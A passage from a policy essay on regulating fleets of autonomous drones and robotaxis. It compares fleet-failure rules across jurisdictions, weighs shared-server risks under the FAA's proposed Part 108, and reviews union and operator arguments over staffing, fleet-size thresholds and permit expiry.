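| California | A company's driverless service | None | The company must direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes |
| UN regulation (draft) | A type of driving system | None | A safety case could include one |
| China | A company's service in a given city | Three, in trial guidelines | Authorities suspended new permits after one |
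| IMO code | One ship | None fixed | Each ship has its own fallback state |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon system | None | Realistic tests, if a swarm counts as one system |

The best existing model is the FAA's set of criteria for Wing's delivery drone, which includes failure tests at the full 20 aircraft per pilot. However, these tests cover only one pilot's aircraft. If ten pilots used the same server, its failure would affect 200 drones, and the single-pilot tests would not show whether they all had room to land.

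Part 108 might also create a new shared cause of failure. Companies that the FAA calls automated data service providers would keep drones apart by comparing their flight plans, and several operators could use the same provider. The FAA would vet these services and test them against industry standards. But if a provider failed, every fleet that relied on it would have to respond at the same time, and the operators might never have rehearsed together.

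A fleet-wide test does not have to be expensive. A regulator could ask the company to run the largest number of vehicles it plans to deploy on a closed site, disconnect the dispatch server, and count how many vehicles reach a safe place. For robotaxis, the company might have to combine a smaller physical test with a simulation, since few test tracks have room for 500 cars.

### The argument over tighter rules

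TTD's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025), a letter from a group of 39 American transport unions, objects that the proposed Part 108 holds drone companies to lower standards than other commercial aviation. The unions want remote pilots and maintenance staff to be certified. They consider five hours of experience too little, because other commercial operators require at least 25 hours of real flights with a check pilot. They also doubt that several data service providers could manage traffic in the same airspace, since the proposal does not explain how the providers would communicate.

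Some in the industry share these concerns about staff. DroneXL (2025) reports Pilot Institute's objection that flight coordinators would have no standard test, while an airline's dispatchers need 200 hours of approved training. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, opposes removing the remote pilot's role, arguing that this undermines certification and clear accountability.

The FAA reasons that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, according to a passage of its proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025). This is a fair description of docked drones, and it means that the software and the drills deserve the scrutiny that pilots used to get. Watching 25 hours of uneventful flights would probably prepare a coordinator for a server failure little better than watching five. An hour of simulated failures in which every drone signals for help would be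 more useful. A mechanic's certificate doesn't help on days when no mechanic visits, so a regulator should also ask how many planted faults the drone's self-check finds.

Operators argue that the proposal is already too strict. NBAA calls the limits on fleet size "ineffective" and gives the example of a company that inspects towers on its own land with 30 drones. The company would need a full certificate because it has more than 25 drones, even though few people are underneath. The Chamber points out that the same design rules would apply to a five-pound drone and a 1,300-pound one. Both want the FAA to stop requiring approval of each operating area, at least for some operators, and a coalition quoted by DLA Piper says such approvals amount to "another waiver system". Operators also fear losing permission for flights they have conducted safely for years under waivers.

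NBAA is right that the number of drones a company owns is a poor measure of risk, but fleet size does matter when the drones share a server. A better threshold would combine the number of drones flying at once under one system with the number of people below. The company with 30 drones over its own land would pass easily. A delivery company with 90 drones over a suburb, which is now within the 100-drone limit for a permit, might not.

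Like the solar farm's trial, the safety records that operators cite are much better evidence about single drones than about fleet-wide failures. Most also come from smaller fleets than the operators want to run.

The Chamber also wants operators to keep a pool of registered drones, so they can swap drones during repairs without notifying the FAA each time. This seems reasonable for routine maintenance. After an unexplained loss, somebody should approve the replacement, but notifying the FAA of the swap would not show why the first drone crashed.

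Permits expire after 24 months, while certificates for larger operations stay valid indefinitely. NBAA objects to this difference and asks for both to be indefinite. The two are inconsistent, but it may be better for both to expire. A large fleet changes its batteries, software and routes faster than a small one, so there is more reason for its approval to expire.
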